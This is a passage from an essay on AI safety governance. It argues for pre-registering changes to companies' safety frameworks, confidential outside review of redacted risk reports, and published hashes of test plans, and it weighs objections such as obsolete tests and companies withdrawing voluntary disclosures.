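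Staff may write more cautiously if they expect the public to read their objections. Halden could let them publish anonymously, or have an outside reviewer summarise the disagreement. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so many people can tell whether the public version is misleading. They still need a safe way to say so, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns publicly.

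### When the evidence is dangerous

Halden cannot publish an exam that would teach people to make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies send detailed results to approved government bodies and publish less. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests sharing dangerous tests privately with governments, other companies and outside evaluators, and publishing a small, partly random sample of them.

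A company can also prove that it has not altered a secret document. Before the trial, Halden would publish a hash of its test plan, which is a short code calculated from the file. Editing even one character of the plan would produce a different code. A reviewer who later received the plan could recalculate the code and confirm that it matched. Zhu used hashes to identify the exact texts of the frameworks in the study. A hash proves only that the plan is unchanged, so someone qualified still has to read the plan and judge its quality.

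Outsiders have to trust a confidential reviewer, so the reviewer should publish as much of the verdict as possible. Under its rules, Anthropic sensibly asks reviewers whether they agree with its reasons for each kind of redaction, and whether any redaction is material to a disagreement they have with the report. Readers can still be left with very little. For example, Anthropic listed one appendix only as "redacted" in the contents of its first Risk Report.

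Companies can also easily skip confidential review. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers using public evidence agreed that the model probably did not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. But Anthropic's decision depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, and the company had not disclosed any outside check of the biological and chemical evidence. The reviewers recommended that an outsider see all the private data and publish a conclusion, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for an earlier Risk Report.

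### Objections

Companies learn things that no entry anticipated, which is a good reason not to limit them to changes they planned. Halden's entry lets it tighten its rules immediately. If an epidemic broke out and the filter stopped doctors from getting help, Halden could also loosen the rule at once by declaring a departure. Pre-registration does not help anyone find a danger that is missing from the framework, but outside reviewers might if they are free to look beyond the company's list.

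Anthropic makes a stronger version of this objection. In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. However, Halden's entry is less demanding than those requirements were. Halden only has to say what evidence would justify relaxing an existing rule, not design safeguards for models that nobody has built. The time involved is still a fair complaint, because staff who run a 600-person trial cannot spend those hours on something more useful.

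Tests also become obsolete, as most of Anthropic's tests of research ability had by February. An entry can address this by setting an expiry date and requiring the company to run the old and new tests on the same model before switching. Readers could then see whether the new test was easier to pass. If no good replacement exists, Halden's entry keeps the old threshold in place, which is safe but could leave an unnecessary filter running for years. An outside reviewer would then have to judge Halden's argument for removing the filter. A list of changes would not help, because it would show only that Halden had retired the test.

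Companies may write entries too vague to constrain them. Goldacre and colleagues found some register entries too imprecise to check, and recommended that papers say so. Before accepting an entry, a reviewer could invent six possible results and ask two outsiders what Halden would have to do after each. If they disagreed, Halden would need to rewrite the entry. This test would miss a precise but lenient entry, such as one that let a model add 30 points to beginners' success rate. Publishing the entries would let critics catch it by comparing the figure with other companies' entries, whereas confidential filing would leave that comparison to the regulator.

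The hardest objection to answer is that companies may stop publishing. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had described it. xAI has never published an account of its revisions, so critics have much less to examine. Confidential review reduces the disadvantages of disclosure, but companies can still leave a voluntary scheme.

A law could require companies to list changes to their safety commitments, though they might respond by moving their promises into documents the law doesn't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their best-known promises outside their legally required documents, so a law that covered only those documents would miss many important revisions. If it covered voluntary documents too, some companies might withdraw them. Large customers could discourage this by refusing to buy from a developer that has no public framework or no record of its changes,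 much as a medical journal can refuse to publish an unregistered trial.
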